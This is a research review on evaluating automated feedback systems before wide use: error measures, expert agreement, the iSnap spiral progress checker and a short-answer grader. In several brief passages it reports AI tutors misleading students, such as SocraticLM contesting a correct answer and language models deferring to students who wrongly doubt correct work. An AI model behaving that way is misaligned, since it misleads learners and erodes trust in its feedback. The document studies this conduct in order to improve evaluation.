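# Evaluating automated feedback systems on accuracy, errors and effects on learners before large-scale use

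## How automated feedback works and how its errors are counted

An automated feedback system is software that judges a student's work and returns a mark, hint, comment or explanation without a person writing it. Teachers use these systems mainly when classes are too large for individual comments. Programming courses have used them for two decades, because a computer can run a student's program and compare its output with the expected output. Other systems grade short answers, essays, handwritten mathematics and whole exams. All of them make mistakes, and an evaluation before wide use has to begin by counting those mistakes, which is harder than it looks.

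### Kinds of feedback

The simplest output is a right/wrong mark. *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (Grabowski, 2026) describes an exam format in which students work on paper and enter each partial result as a single capital letter in a printed table. A language model that accepts images reads the letters, and software awards the points.

A progress indicator gives feedback on unfinished work. *A Multicriteria Evaluation for Data-Driven Programming Feedback Systems* (Shabrina, Marwan and colleagues, 2022) studied one in iSnap, an environment where beginners build programs by dragging blocks together. The task was to draw a square spiral. A panel listed four objectives, and each turned green when the system detected the code for it, then red if a later edit broke it.

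Feedback can also include hints on how to fix a program. In *Investigating the Essential of Meaningful Automated Formative Feedback for Programming Assignments*, Hao, Wilson and colleagues (2019) gave three groups of programming students increasingly detailed feedback. The first group saw which tests their programs had failed, the second also saw the expected output beside the actual output, and the third saw all of this plus a hint.

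Some systems judge answers in written comments. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) had the language model GPT-4 comment on a 38-exercise mock exam in statistics at the University of Munich, and gave it the lecturers' solutions. Most comments explained why an answer was right or wrong, but few covered deeper concepts or gave study advice.

Finally, mistakes in tutoring dialogue can continue over several turns. In *DICE*, Pal, Ji and Srihari (2026) reproduce an exchange about the cost of copying and binding a manuscript. The student correctly answers 270. The tutor, a system called SocraticLM, replies that the student seems to have left out the sales tax, and the student changes the answer to 250. After more prompting, the student returns to 270, and the tutor questions it again before accepting it.

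Until recently, few studies examined feedback systems that hold a conversation with learners. *Exploring the Role of Automated Feedback in Programming Education* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies and found 36 systems that indicated correctness, 25 that gave hints on what the task required, and seven that held a conversation. Its search ended in September 2024, so conversational systems are probably more common now.

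### Hand-written rules and rules drawn from data

The older way for automated feedback systems to judge student work is to apply rules written by hand. *A Survey on Feedback Types in Automated Programming Assessment Systems* (Frankford, Antensteiner and colleagues, 2025) describes one such design, by Singh and colleagues. The software starts from a correct program and a model of typical errors, then searches for the smallest set of corrections that makes the student's program behave like the correct one. It can repair only errors that the model covers.

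A data-driven system derives its rules from earlier students' work. For the spiral task, Shabrina and colleagues started with correct solutions that students submitted in 2016 and 2017. They converted each solution into a syntax tree, a diagram of the program's structure, and cut the trees into small fragments. Where students had solved a step in different ways, the algorithm combined the alternatives into an either/or fragment. It then discarded fragments found in fewer than 90% of correct solutions and clustered the rest into seven features. Two experts grouped the features into the four objectives and gave them plain-language labels. When a new student edits a program, the software checks which of the seven features are present.

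The procedure measures how closely a student's work resembles past correct work, and work that resembles it is usually but not always correct. A student who solves the task in a new way may lose credit for a good solution because it lacks the expected features. Similarly, Frankford and colleagues report that a grader called Algo+ sometimes under-marked correct programs that were not in its reference set. An older letter detector that Grabowski tested failed on cursive letters and the hooked European "G" because its training collection had none. The system can also pass incorrect work. For one objective, the spiral checker looked for a loop inside a loop but ignored the numbers that controlled them, so it passed programs that repeated the wrong number of times.

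Hand-written logic can also be wrong. *Automated Grading of Automata with ACL2s* (2023) presents a checker that compares a student's automaton, an abstract machine that accepts or rejects strings of symbols, with the correct one. The checker can declare two machines equivalent when they are not, most likely when they disagree on only a few strings. While a rule-based system fails on cases its author did not anticipate, a data-driven system fails on work unlike its data, so an evaluator who tests it only on typical solutions will overrate it. Language models have no short list of rules or reference solutions to inspect, so their weak spots are harder to predict.

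### Four outcomes and five measures

When a system judges a piece of work as right or wrong, four things can happen. It can accept right work (RA) or reject it (RR), and it can accept wrong work (WA) or reject it (WR). RR is a false rejection and WA a false acceptance. Evaluators combine the four counts in five common measures:

- Accuracy = (RA + WR) / (RA + RR + WA + WR), the share of all judgements that match the experts'.
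- False-acceptance rate = WA / (WA + WR), the share of wrong work that the system passes.
- False-rejection rate = RR / (RA + RR), the share of right work that it fails.
- Precision = RA / (RA + WA), the share of acceptances that are deserved.
- Recall = RA / (RA + RR), the share of right work accepted, or one minus the false-rejection rate.

Precision and recall change meaning if the researcher treats the *error* as the thing to find. Precision is then the share of reported errors that are real, WR / (WR + RR), and recall is the share of real errors that the system reports, WR / (WR + WA). *Towards Trustworthy AutoGrading of Short, Multi-lingual, Multi-type Answers* (2022) uses these definitions and argues for favoring precision over recall because students learn more from precision.

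Suppose two graders each judge the same 1,000 answers, of which 500 are right and 500 wrong. Each makes 100 mistakes.

| | Lenient grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|
| Right work accepted | 490 | 410 |
| Right work rejected | 10 | 90 |
| Wrong work accepted | 90 | 10 |
| Wrong work rejected | 410 | 490 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| False-acceptance rate | 18% | 2% |
| False-rejection rate | 2% | 18% |
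| Precision | 84.5% | 97.6% |
| Recall | 98% | 82% |

Two feedback systems can be equally accurate but make different kinds of errors, and a student would soon notice the difference. Grabowski ran the model Grok-4.3 twice on 3,141 exam answers, first with only the page image and then with the reference solution added as a hint. Without the hint, it made 1 false acceptance and 239 false rejections. With the hint, it relied on the reference letters and made 193 false acceptances and 39 false rejections. The accuracy of its right/wrong judgements barely changed, from about 92.4% to 92.6%, but its false-acceptance rate rose from roughly 0.1% to 26%.

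Now keep both error rates fixed and change only the class. If *w* is the share of answers that are wrong, then

accuracy = 1 − [*w* × false-acceptance rate + (1 − *w*) × false-rejection rate].

| Share of answers that are wrong | Lenient grader's accuracy | Strict grader's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.8% | 85.2% |
| 50% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 80% | 85.2% | 94.8% |

The graders are the same in both classes, but the lenient one looks excellent in the strong class and mediocre in the weak one, so a developer could get a flattering figure by choosing the class. Precision varies even more between the classes. In the weak class, the lenient grader accepts 340 answers, of which 144 are wrong, so about 42% of the students told they are correct are misled, and these are the students with the most to learn.

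The Munich comments show the same dependence in real data, though Herklotz and colleagues counted any misleading statement in a comment as an error, whatever the verdict. They found errors in about 7% of 2,389 comments, with a rate of about 2.6% for comments on correct answers and 11% for comments on incorrect ones. At those rates, a class that answered 90% of the questions correctly would receive errors in about 3.4% of its comments, and a class that answered 30% correctly would receive them in about 8.5%.

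An evaluator therefore needs right and wrong work in the test set, in known amounts, and a separate rate for each. Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026), in *TrussTutor-Bench*, show what a one-sided test would miss. They gave thirteen language models 200 problems about trusses, the frameworks of bars that engineering students learn to analyse. When the student's solution contained a planted error, every model caught nearly all of them, between 90.4% and 100%. When the solution was right but the student insisted it was wrong, models rejected correct work on problems they had themselves solved in anything from 1.6% to 50.0% of cases. A test on planted errors alone would have rated all thirteen about equally safe. (The researchers did not also ask a neutral question about the correct work, so part of the gap may be general suspicion and not deference to the student.)

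Error rates can also differ between groups of students, which is visible only when the rates are broken down by group. *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (2026) compared how graders treated matched answers in standard and in second-language English. The graders rejected correct answers only when they were written in second-language English.

Whether false rejection or false acceptance is worse depends on how the feedback is used. Grabowski considers false rejection the harmful error because it takes away earned points, while a false acceptance is at worst lenient. That view is fair for a final exam but much weaker for practice work, where a student who reads "correct" has no reason to look again. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) cites an experiment in which wrong answers marked as right harmed learning. False acceptances are also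 harder to find after release. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that students do not usually complain about points they did not earn. A university that relies on complaints to catch errors will therefore miss most false acceptances.

### Two meanings of "false positive"

Research papers usually use the terms "false positive" and "false negative" rather than false acceptance and false rejection, but they differ on which error each term means. Grabowski, Shabrina and colleagues and most exam graders treat correct work as the positive case, so a false positive is wrong work that passes. Researchers who study debugging help tend to treat a bug as the positive case. In *Exploring the Responses of Large Language Models to Beginner Programmers' Help Requests* (2023), a false positive is a reported problem that does not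 exist. The older model, GPT-3.5, reported at least one such problem in 48% of 150 replies; in one, it told a student to delete an extra closing brace that was not there. *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026) uses the term in a related way, for a generated test that both the student's program and the reference solution fail. This happened with 24% of the tests.

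A "low false-positive rate" can mean that the system accepts little wrong work, or that it seldom finds faults in correct work. *Seeing the Big Picture* (Henkel, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in both senses. Its table of results for handwritten arithmetic lists 20.8% of the verdicts of one model, Claude 3.5, as false negatives, but its text calls the same figure false positives and explains them as wrong answers accepted. Right and wrong answers were almost equally common in the data, so it is hard to tell from the totals which error the model made. This report therefore uses plainer terms. Pal and colleagues also use "false acceptance", and they use "over-intervention" for cases where a tutor keeps correcting a student who is already right.

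### How certain is the expert standard?

Every formula above depends on knowing which answers are right. This is nearly possible for trusses, because Apostolakis and colleagues solved each problem by two independent methods and had a person check the result. Elsewhere, the standard is the judgement of teachers, who do not always agree.

Henkel and colleagues had human graders agree almost perfectly on arithmetic. On 150 drawings that pupils had made to answer mathematics questions, two expert teachers agreed about 76% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck, and a statistic called kappa removes it:

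kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa runs from 0 at chance level to 1 for perfect agreement. The two teachers agreed 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.45, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 56%. A system that copied one teacher perfectly would therefore score 76% against the other.

Human graders can agree even less on programming assignments. In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, Messer, Brown and colleagues (2024) recruited 28 student graders, most of them new to grading, and had groups of four grade the same 40 assignments. Agreement on correctness averaged 0.2 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa for which 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. That figure is probably too low, because most of the assignments earned high grades and alpha understates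 agreement when one grade dominates. The high grades don't as easily explain a second result. The study included one assignment twice, and of the 22 graders who did not notice, only one gave it the same four grades both times.

Automated systems and human raters also tend to have trouble with the same work. In *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), human raters agreed exactly on 78% of the French essays that all the compared models scored correctly, and on 63% of those that all the models got wrong. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that models agreed less with human scores where the humans agreed less among themselves. In one of its datasets, all three raters gave the same score to only 25.9% of the items. Some of what an evaluation counts as machine error is therefore disagreement among people about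 the right answer. To separate this disagreement from the system's own errors, an evaluator can report human agreement beside the system's accuracy, and also report error rates for only the items on which the human raters agreed.

In Munich, one author read all 2,389 comments, and a second author reviewed only those the first had flagged. The second review could remove false alarms but could not catch errors the first reader had missed, so the 7% may be somewhat low.

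### What else an evaluator can measure

Error rates describe the system but not what students do with its output, so Shabrina and colleagues made accuracy only the first of five criteria. The most immediate effect to observe is whether students follow the feedback, ignore it, or break something that worked. Good feedback does not always change behaviour in the expected way. In the 2026 *Classroom Study*, students who received valid tests had the highest pass rates but did not need fewer submissions to pass.

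Completion time and number of attempts are easy to log but can be misleading, since a student may finish quickly by copying a fix. Measuring learning requires a post-test, taken later and without help. Frankford and colleagues cite a large randomised study by Ahmed and colleagues in which adaptive feedback helped beginners fix compilation errors faster in lab sessions, but exam results showed no corresponding gain in understanding.

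Data on motivation and trust usually come from surveys or from buttons under the feedback, and neither can replace expert checking. In *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026), students could vote each comment "Good" or "Poor". The "Poor" comments included 12 that reported an error where there was none, but also three that were correct and that the students had used in their final solutions. Students also tended to wait several submissions before casting a negative vote. When Frankford and colleagues compared compiler messages, unit tests and language-model feedback with over 200 students, the students rated the unit tests most helpful but performed best with the language model. Jung and colleagues found that evaluations emphasised short-term performance and paid little attention to long-term outcomes.

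## A programming progress checker evaluated on five criteria

Shabrina and colleagues thought that earlier studies of programming feedback had not gone far enough. Most reported test scores, completion rates or accuracy, but instructors can't learn from those figures what students do when the feedback is wrong. In spring 2020 they recorded every edit that 27 students made while programming the square spiral in iSnap. They asked five questions about the progress checker: how accurate it was, how it guided students through the task, which of its parts helped them finish, what happened when it was wrong, and how students responded to it in general.

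The research group already had reason to think that feedback quality affects what students do later. iSnap extends Snap!, a programming language for teaching, and offers hints on request, each suggesting a single next edit. Price's doctoral thesis on the tool, *iSnap*, combined evaluations of hint quality with studies of how students seek help. Shabrina and colleagues also summarise two of the group's earlier experiments. In 2017, Price, Zhi and Barnes found that students whose first few hints were good tended to use more hints afterwards. In 2019, Marwan, Williams and Price found that hints improved learning on similar later tasks when students were also prompted to explain the hints.

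### How past solutions became four objectives

In the exercise, students write a custom block, Snap!'s term for a function, that draws a square spiral with a chosen number of rotations. One rotation has four sides, so the drawing loop has to run four times per rotation. Inside the loop, the program moves forward, turns 90 degrees and makes the next side a little longer. A good solution takes about ten lines.

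The checker's rules came from 52 correct solutions in the logs of 174 earlier students, according to a 2021 paper by Marwan, Shi and colleagues, *Just a Few Expert Constraints Can Help*. Each fragment that the algorithm cut from their syntax trees is one element of the program together with up to two of the elements that enclose it and up to four that sit inside it. Many fragments were near-duplicates, so for each pair the algorithm compared the sets of code snapshots, A and B, in which they occurred:

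J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity of two fragments is 1 when they always occur together and 0 when they never do. If it exceeded 0.975, the algorithm dropped the smaller fragment.

The 90% cut-off meant that a fragment had to appear in at least 47 of the 52 solutions. If 30 students had put one loop inside another and 22 had used a single loop with a multiplication, neither fragment would meet the cut-off alone, but all 52 solutions would contain the either/or fragment that combines them. The clustering stopped at seven features because further merging would have made it harder to tell one stage of a student's work from the next.

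A 90% threshold keeps whatever almost everyone did, including habits unrelated to correctness. Earlier students had mostly turned left when drawing the spiral, so the checker required a left turn. Many had begun their main script with a "when green flag clicked" block, so the checker accepted that block as an alternative to using the custom block.

Little of the work was manual. *Immediate Data-Driven Positive Feedback Increases Engagement on Programming Homework for Novices* (Marwan, Price and colleagues, 2020) reports that the first author did the grouping and labelling and the last author briefly reviewed the result.

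| Objective | Label on the student's screen | What the checker tested for |
|---|---|---|
| Custom block | "Make a Squiral custom block and use it in your code" | A custom block and its use in the main script, or the start block in place of part of this |
| Rotation | "The Squiral custom block rotates the correct number of times" | One loop inside another, or a loop with a multiplication |
| Side length | "The length of each side of the Squiral is based on a variable" | A variable in the "move" block inside a loop |
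| Growth | "The length of the Squiral increases with each side" | "Move", left "turn" and "change variable" blocks inside a loop |

(The group's papers differ on some details of these rules, such as which objective required the block that lowers the pen.)

The labels describe what a program should do, while the rules describe which blocks it should contain. Marwan and colleagues knew that the two did not match exactly, but accepted this because they wanted a few short labels that beginners could understand. The mismatch is greatest for the rotation objective, whose label refers to the correct number of times although its rule contains no number.

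Along with the colours, pop-up messages congratulated students who completed or repaired an objective and encouraged those who had made no progress for more than three minutes. Other tutors similarly divide the work between an algorithm and an expert. In the logic tutor of *Investigating the Impact and Student Perceptions of Guided Parsons Problems* (2025), a clustering algorithm extracted intermediate goals from earlier students' logs, and an instructor verified the goals.

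### Accuracy and the cases left out of it

To measure accuracy, Shabrina and colleagues replayed the logs and marked every moment when the checker coloured an objective, plus every moment when it should have done so and didn't. A student received anywhere from one to about 200 judgements. The checker recognised 83% of completed objectives and 61% of incomplete ones, which makes its false-rejection rate 17%, its false-acceptance rate 39% and its accuracy 76%. The paper gives only rates, but scaled to 200 judgements they correspond to roughly these counts:

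| | Objective really complete | Objective really incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 113 | 25 |
| Red, or no detection | 23 | 39 |

The 39 in the lower right are objectives that a student had finished and then broken, and that the checker correctly turned red. The researchers left out objectives that were not yet complete and stayed grey. They argued that grey is ambiguous, because the checker may not have judged the work at all, and that such moments are so frequent that they would vastly outnumber the rest.

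Both reasons are fair, but grey is excluded only when the work is unfinished, and still counts as a false rejection when the work is finished. Adding 400 of the excluded, correct grey moments to the 200 judgements would lower the false-acceptance rate from 39% to about 5% and raise accuracy to 92%, without changing what any student saw. The 39% is therefore not comparable with the false-acceptance rate of a grader that judges each answer once. It means that when an objective was unfinished and the checker showed a colour other than grey, that colour was green 39% of the time.

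The accuracy figure also depends on how mistimed detections are counted. Of the correct detections of finished objectives, 46% came slightly before or after the student had finished. The paper says that accuracy could be as low as 55% if these count as wrong. Its other rates imply something closer to 50%, so it may have counted the mistimed cases a little differently here. I am inclined to count at least the early ones as errors, since an early green is a false acceptance until the student finishes.

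The expert labels used as the standard are also uncertain. The paper's own authors tagged the judgements and give no figure for how well they agreed. In Marwan and colleagues' 2021 re-analysis of the same 27 students, two experts labelled 687 snapshots. When they worked independently, their kappa was between 0.5 and 0.67, partly because a difference of a single edit counted as a disagreement. Some of the "early" and "late" detections probably reflect the same uncertainty about when an objective is finished.

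The re-analysis also gives separate results for each objective. The checker was lenient on the custom-block objective, with 94% recall but only 44% precision, so more than half of its acceptances were undeserved. It was strict on the growth objective, with 79% precision and 55% recall. These rates are not directly comparable with the 76% because the experts labelled moments when a student was close to finishing or a model changed its verdict.

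### Guidance through the task

Shabrina's team next examined whether the checker led students along a sensible route. They drew each attempt as a path through states, where a state is the set of objectives complete at that point. A student might go from the start to {side length}, then to {side length, custom block}, and return to {side length} after deleting the custom block. The researchers drew one diagram from their own judgements and another from the checker's. To make the diagrams legible, they removed transitions that only one or two students had made, then all backward steps, then detours in which a student removed code and immediately put it back.

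In the experts' diagram, 16 of the 25 listed attempts began with the side-length objective. These students built the drawing loop in the open workspace and later moved it into a custom block. In the checker's diagram, every listed attempt began with the custom block, because the checker detected side length only inside one. For students on the most common route, the side-length objective therefore stayed grey for part of the attempt even though their code was correct. A human tutor could have confirmed that it was. Four students ignored the objectives. They wrote long sequences of "move" and "turn" blocks without a loop, received no feedback, and still drew a spiral.

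Removing rare transitions from the diagrams makes the checker's failures harder to find, because a checker built from common solutions is most likely to fail on unusual routes. The diagrams are more useful for seeing how the checker treats a typical student.

The researchers also noticed that students who broke an objective usually restored it immediately, and took this as a sign that the checker can steer students back. They may be right, but the same pattern would appear without a checker, because people who program with blocks constantly pull a stack apart to insert something and then close it again.

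By the end, 25 of the 27 students (93%) had a program that drew a spiral, although some of the programs had flaws. The 2022 paper has no control group to compare this figure with. In their 2020 paper, Marwan and colleagues used the previous year's class as a rough control group. That class had the same instructor and did the same exercise without the checker. On a 12-point rubric, students with the checker averaged 86.4% and students without it averaged 76.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19).

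According to the same paper, the 2020 class had 42 students. Because of a deployment problem, the first 15 to finish never had the checker, so the 27 who did were the later finishers. To match, the researchers dropped the earliest 36% of finishers from the 2019 class. Both classes could also request hints, and students with the checker followed 67% of theirs, compared with 40% in 2019. The hints may therefore partly explain the 25 working programs.

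The clearest difference between the classes was working time, with a median of 34.8 minutes with the checker and 13.5 minutes without it. Marwan and colleagues interpreted the extra time as engagement because 11 of the 15 students in the 2019 group who finished in less than the median time had submitted incorrect work. Two years later, the research group listed extra time among the harms. Extra time can be engagement if a student's program is still incorrect, or a harm if it is already correct. In the 2020 comparison, timing stopped when a student completed the task, so work after that point does not explain the longer times.

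### Two students who came back

The researchers studied two students, whom they call Lime and Jade, to find out which parts of the checker helped. Both had tried the exercise without the checker, given up, and returned when it became available.

Lime's first program looped a fixed 15 times, moved twice the intended length and never lengthened the side. Lime stopped after 18 minutes. With the objectives on the screen, Lime replaced the 15 with 4 × rotations, put the plain length variable in the "move" block and added a step that increased it, reaching a correct program in almost 30 minutes. Jade's first program had most of the right blocks but in the wrong places, and it used a constant for the side length. Jade gave up after about 17 minutes, then reached a correct program in 14 and a half minutes with the checker.

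Lime's three repairs correspond closely to three of the four labels, so the wording of the objectives may largely explain them. A printed list of the four objectives might have helped as much as the colours, but the study had no group with only a list. Both students had also chosen to return for a second attempt, after 17 or 18 minutes of practice. Their cases show how the checker could help, but its effect cannot be separated from that of trying again.

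### What happened after wrong feedback

To analyse errors, Shabrina and colleagues used the checker's first judgement on each objective for each student, because they expected first judgements to have the most influence. That gave 27 × 4 = 108 cases.

| First judgement | Custom block | Rotation | Side length | Growth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green at the right time | 9 | 0 | 11 | 2 | 22 |
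| Correctly not marked complete | 1 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 22 |
| False acceptance | 5 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| False rejection | 0 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Green too early | 11 | 5 | 2 | 11 | 29 |
| Green too late | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 9 |

In total, 44 judgements were right, 26 were wrong and 38 were mistimed. All the false acceptances concerned the custom block or the rotation count, and all the false rejections concerned side length or growth. The rotation objective turned green for 16 students, always at the wrong moment. Nine of them never completed it, five completed it later, and two had completed it some time before.

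The researchers then looked in the logs for three kinds of harm. The feedback might lead a student to keep incorrect or clumsy code, spend extra time, or submit a partly correct program too early.

| Faulty judgement | Cases | Cases with harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance | 14 | 11 | 79% |
| False rejection | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| Too early | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Too late | 9 | 3 | 33% |
| All | 64 | 26 | 41% |

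Several judgements could contribute to one harm, so these 26 judgements do not represent 26 harmed students. The paper's counts by type add up to 17 harms: three cases of keeping poor code, seven of extra time and seven of early submission. The samples are also small. Even if the judgements were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 52% to 92% for false acceptances and from about 9% to 53% for false rejections.

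A larger problem is that the paper gives no harm rate for the 44 correct judgements. Some students who received accurate feedback must also have kept clumsy code, worked longer than necessary or submitted too early. Without that rate for comparison, the table shows how often errors and harm occurred together but not how much harm the errors caused. The individual cases give a better idea of what caused the harm.

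A student called Cyan built a custom block with a loop inside a loop, and three objectives turned green. Cyan then put the step that lengthens the side in a separate loop outside the custom block. The fourth objective, for growth, turned green, but the program could not draw a spiral. To fix it, Cyan had to disregard the green objectives, move the step into the custom block and correct the rotation count. Two other students also reached four green objectives with programs that did not work, and both eventually fixed them. In all three cases, a missing or incorrect drawing revealed the error.

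A student called Azure had a fully correct program and drawing after 2 minutes and 24 seconds. The growth objective stayed grey because Azure had used a different "turn" block from earlier students, almost certainly the one that turns right. Azure kept changing the program, broke it, and submitted another correct version after 12 more minutes, with the objective still grey. Another student, Blue, had a correct program and drawing after 67 minutes but kept working for another 36.

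A student, Indigo, wrote a loop inside a loop with the wrong counts. The program drew a spiral, all four objectives turned green, and Indigo submitted it. Five other students did much the same, with loop counts such as size × size or 2 × sides. *The Impact of Data-driven Positive Programming Feedback* (Shabrina, Marwan and colleagues, 2020), an earlier account of the class, explains how such a program can look correct. If the size is 10 and the number of rotations is 25, size × size gives 100 repetitions, the same as 4 × 25. With most other inputs, the drawing would be wrong.

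The 2021 re-analysis describes a less obvious way that a false acceptance can do harm. When one student, Em, placed the start block, the custom-block objective immediately turned green. Em later built a proper custom block, but nothing on the screen changed because the objective was already green. Em deleted the block, never made another, and spent 55 minutes drawing the spiral piece by piece.

The checker failed to correct Indigo's misunderstanding, but Indigo would probably have submitted early without it too. *Adaptive Immediate Feedback for Block-Based Programming*, by Marwan, Akram and colleagues, reports on students in the group's 2021 randomised trial who had no checker and submitted incomplete code. In 91% of those cases, the program seemed to produce the right output. Beginners apparently tend to stop when the output looks right, with or without green objectives.

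The evidence that an error caused harm is stronger for Azure, whose program and drawing were correct and who had no visible reason to continue except the grey objective. Marwan and colleagues also report that a few students with the checker kept working after they had finished, which did not happen in the 2019 class. So although false acceptances coincided with harm three times as often, there is better evidence that false rejections caused it. False acceptances can still do harm, because a checker is most useful for flaws that the drawing conceals, and a student who sees four green objectives has one more reason not to look for them.

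### How the class responded in general

The last criterion concerns patterns across the whole class. The researchers divided each attempt into an opening phase, in which objectives turned green for the first time, a repair phase, in which students broke and restored them, and a final phase with no further changes. They also separated active time from idle time, counting any gap of more than three minutes between edits as idle.

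Eighteen of the 27 students spent at most eight minutes in the final phase and then submitted, even if the checker's judgements were wrong. Seven of the other nine worked for 12 to 56 minutes on a program with at least one undetected objective and submitted it without any further change in colour. As in the individual cases, many students seem to have used the objectives to decide when to stop.

The evidence on motivation is weaker. Students who received more early greens had less idle time in the opening phase, and Shabrina and colleagues suggest that positive feedback may motivate students even when it is premature. But 16 students had no idle time in that phase, so the trend depends on the other 11. The paper reports no statistical test. A three-minute gap could mean boredom, a phone call or hard thinking. Idle time also fell in the repair phase after incorrect judgements, presumably because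 those students were busy with programs that did not work. If both encouragement and confusion reduce idle time, idle time is a poor measure of motivation. The encouraging message that appeared after three minutes without progress may also have shortened some pauses.

Marwan, Gao and Fisk had already used idle time to measure engagement in a 2020 pilot, in which high-school students worked with an earlier checker based on hand-written rules. They also found that the checker significantly increased students' intention to continue in computer science. The 2022 study did not measure this intention, and it had no learning test, so its results don't show whether students like Indigo went on to misunderstand loops or whether Azure learned anything from the extra 12 minutes.

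### The recommendation and the later versions

Shabrina and colleagues concluded that data-driven feedback systems, at least in programming, should be evaluated on several criteria, including errors and their effects, before large-scale use. They also recommended planning remedies for the harms observed, telling students that the system can be wrong, encouraging them to evaluate their own work, and updating the rules to cover new kinds of solutions as they appear.

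The study's results support the main recommendation. Nobody could have inferred from an accuracy of 76% that the rotation objective never turned green on time, or that a right turn could delay a student by 12 minutes. The method is laborious, however, because experts had to replay the 4,480 edits that 27 students made on one short exercise. A pilot of this size can also miss rarer problems. If an error affects one student in 20, the chance that none of 27 students encounters it is 0.95²⁷, or about 25%.

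The group's next version shows why it matters which errors developers fix first. In 2021, Marwan and colleagues had experts inspect the false detections for 18 of the 27 students and make three changes to the rules. The new rules no longer counted the start block towards the custom-block objective, allowed the block that lowers the pen to be outside the custom block, and accepted right turns.

| Objective | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
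|---|---|---|
| Custom block | 57% | 91% |
| Rotation | 77% | 81% |
| Side length | 82% | 88% |
| Growth | 80% | 93% |

Three small edits raised overall accuracy from 74% to 88%. This probably overstates the improvement somewhat, because the test included the students whose errors had prompted the changes. The revised checker also made new errors. When a student called Jo added a block after the custom block in the main script, the checker withdrew its approval because it required the custom block to come last, as it had for 94% of students.

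None of the three changes dealt with the loop counts that had misled Indigo. The experts aimed to fix the most common mismatches and set aside errors they attributed to known limits of the algorithm. For the rotation objective, recall rose from 63% to 85%, but precision fell from 70% to 69%. Yet this objective accounted for nine of the 14 false acceptances in the 2022 analysis, and false acceptances were the errors that most often coincided with harm. If the experts had ranked errors by their effects on students, the loop counts would have been near the top.

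The version in the 2021 trial replaced the simple colours with a progress bar for each objective. The bar stopped at 95%, and students had to decide for themselves when an objective was complete. A notice explained that the checker sometimes failed to recognise correct solutions. Marwan and colleagues randomly assigned 50 students in an introductory course to work on three exercises, including the spiral, with or without the checker. Students with the checker scored about 8 percentage points higher (p = 0.025) and were 20 points more likely to submit a fully correct program (p = 0.01). On the spiral, 95.7% of students with the checker submitted a fully correct program, compared with 57.7% of those without it.

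This is much better evidence than the 25 working programs of 2020 that the checker helps students finish. However, each item in the marking rubric roughly matched one of the checker's objectives, so students with the checker could track their progress on something close to the marking scheme, although both groups had detailed written instructions.

The trial also measured learning. On a later exercise without the checker, students who had used it averaged 91.6% and the others averaged 86.5% (p = 0.31). On a seven-question post-test, checker users averaged 89.1% and the others 83.1% (p = 0.23). Both differences favour the checker, but the trial, with 50 students, was too small to distinguish them from chance. Of the 20 checker users who answered a survey, five complained that the progress bars were not always correct, and one said a bar sometimes got stuck at 95%, which was the intended limit.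 The paper does not report how many false acceptances and false rejections occurred during the trial or what students did after them, so it is unclear whether the new design reduced the harms the 2020 class had experienced.

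## A short-answer grader and the learning lost to its mistakes

The spiral study gave no harm rate for correct judgements, so we can't use it to work out how much harm the errors added. A research group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign addressed this gap with a different system, which grades short written answers. After the feedback, the researchers gave students a second, matched set of questions. They then compared students whose answers the system had misjudged with students whose answers it had judged correctly. This gave an estimate of the learning lost per error, which an evaluator can multiply by the number of errors a grader makes.

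Each question shows a few lines of Python code and asks students to explain in plain English what the code does. An answer must be correct and unambiguous, and must give the code's purpose instead of reciting it line by line. Students who can do this tend to write better programs, but few courses set such questions because somebody has to read the answers. The Illinois course, an introduction to programming for students of non-technical subjects, had about 600 students a semester.

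### How the grader decides

Fowler, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Autograding “Explain in Plain English” questions using NLP*, describe a very simple piece of software. It corrects the spelling of an answer, puts it in lower case and splits it into words. For each question, it looks only for the most common words in the training answers (the top 40%) and the most common pairs of adjacent words (the top 20%). An answer becomes a list of ones and zeros, x₁ to xₙ, with a one for each word or pair that it contains. A logistic regression turns the list into a probability:

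P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

The weights, b, come from 500 to 600 earlier, human-graded answers to each question. If the code tests whether a number is even, the word "even" raises the probability and "odd" lowers it. The grader accepts the answer if the probability is above a threshold, so a lower threshold means fewer false rejections and more false acceptances. The instructor chose a lenient setting because they believed false rejections would do the course more harm. On an exam in spring 2020, the grader rejected 10% of right answers and accepted 15% of wrong ones, for an accuracy of 87%.

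Most of its errors follow from this design. The grader tended to reject the correct answer "whether the variable is even or odd" because it contains the wrong word as well as the right one. It rejected "returns the largest variable" but accepted the same answer with "number" in place of "variable", since few earlier students had written "variable". Wrong answers passed when they had the right words in the wrong order, or when an early "not" reversed the meaning of later words.

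Fowler and colleagues also had eight teaching assistants grade 100 of the exam answers. The assistants' accuracy ranged from 66% to 93%. The four with half an hour of training averaged 89%, and the four with five minutes averaged 81%. The grader's 87% was not statistically distinguishable from either group's average, but with only four people in each group, the test could easily have missed a real difference. Still, giving the work to an average assistant would not have eliminated the errors.

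That result may not hold for other questions. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) analysed 890 results from studies in which language models scored schoolchildren's short answers. How hard a question was for people to score had no observable effect on how well the models scored it, and some of the easiest questions for people were the hardest for models.

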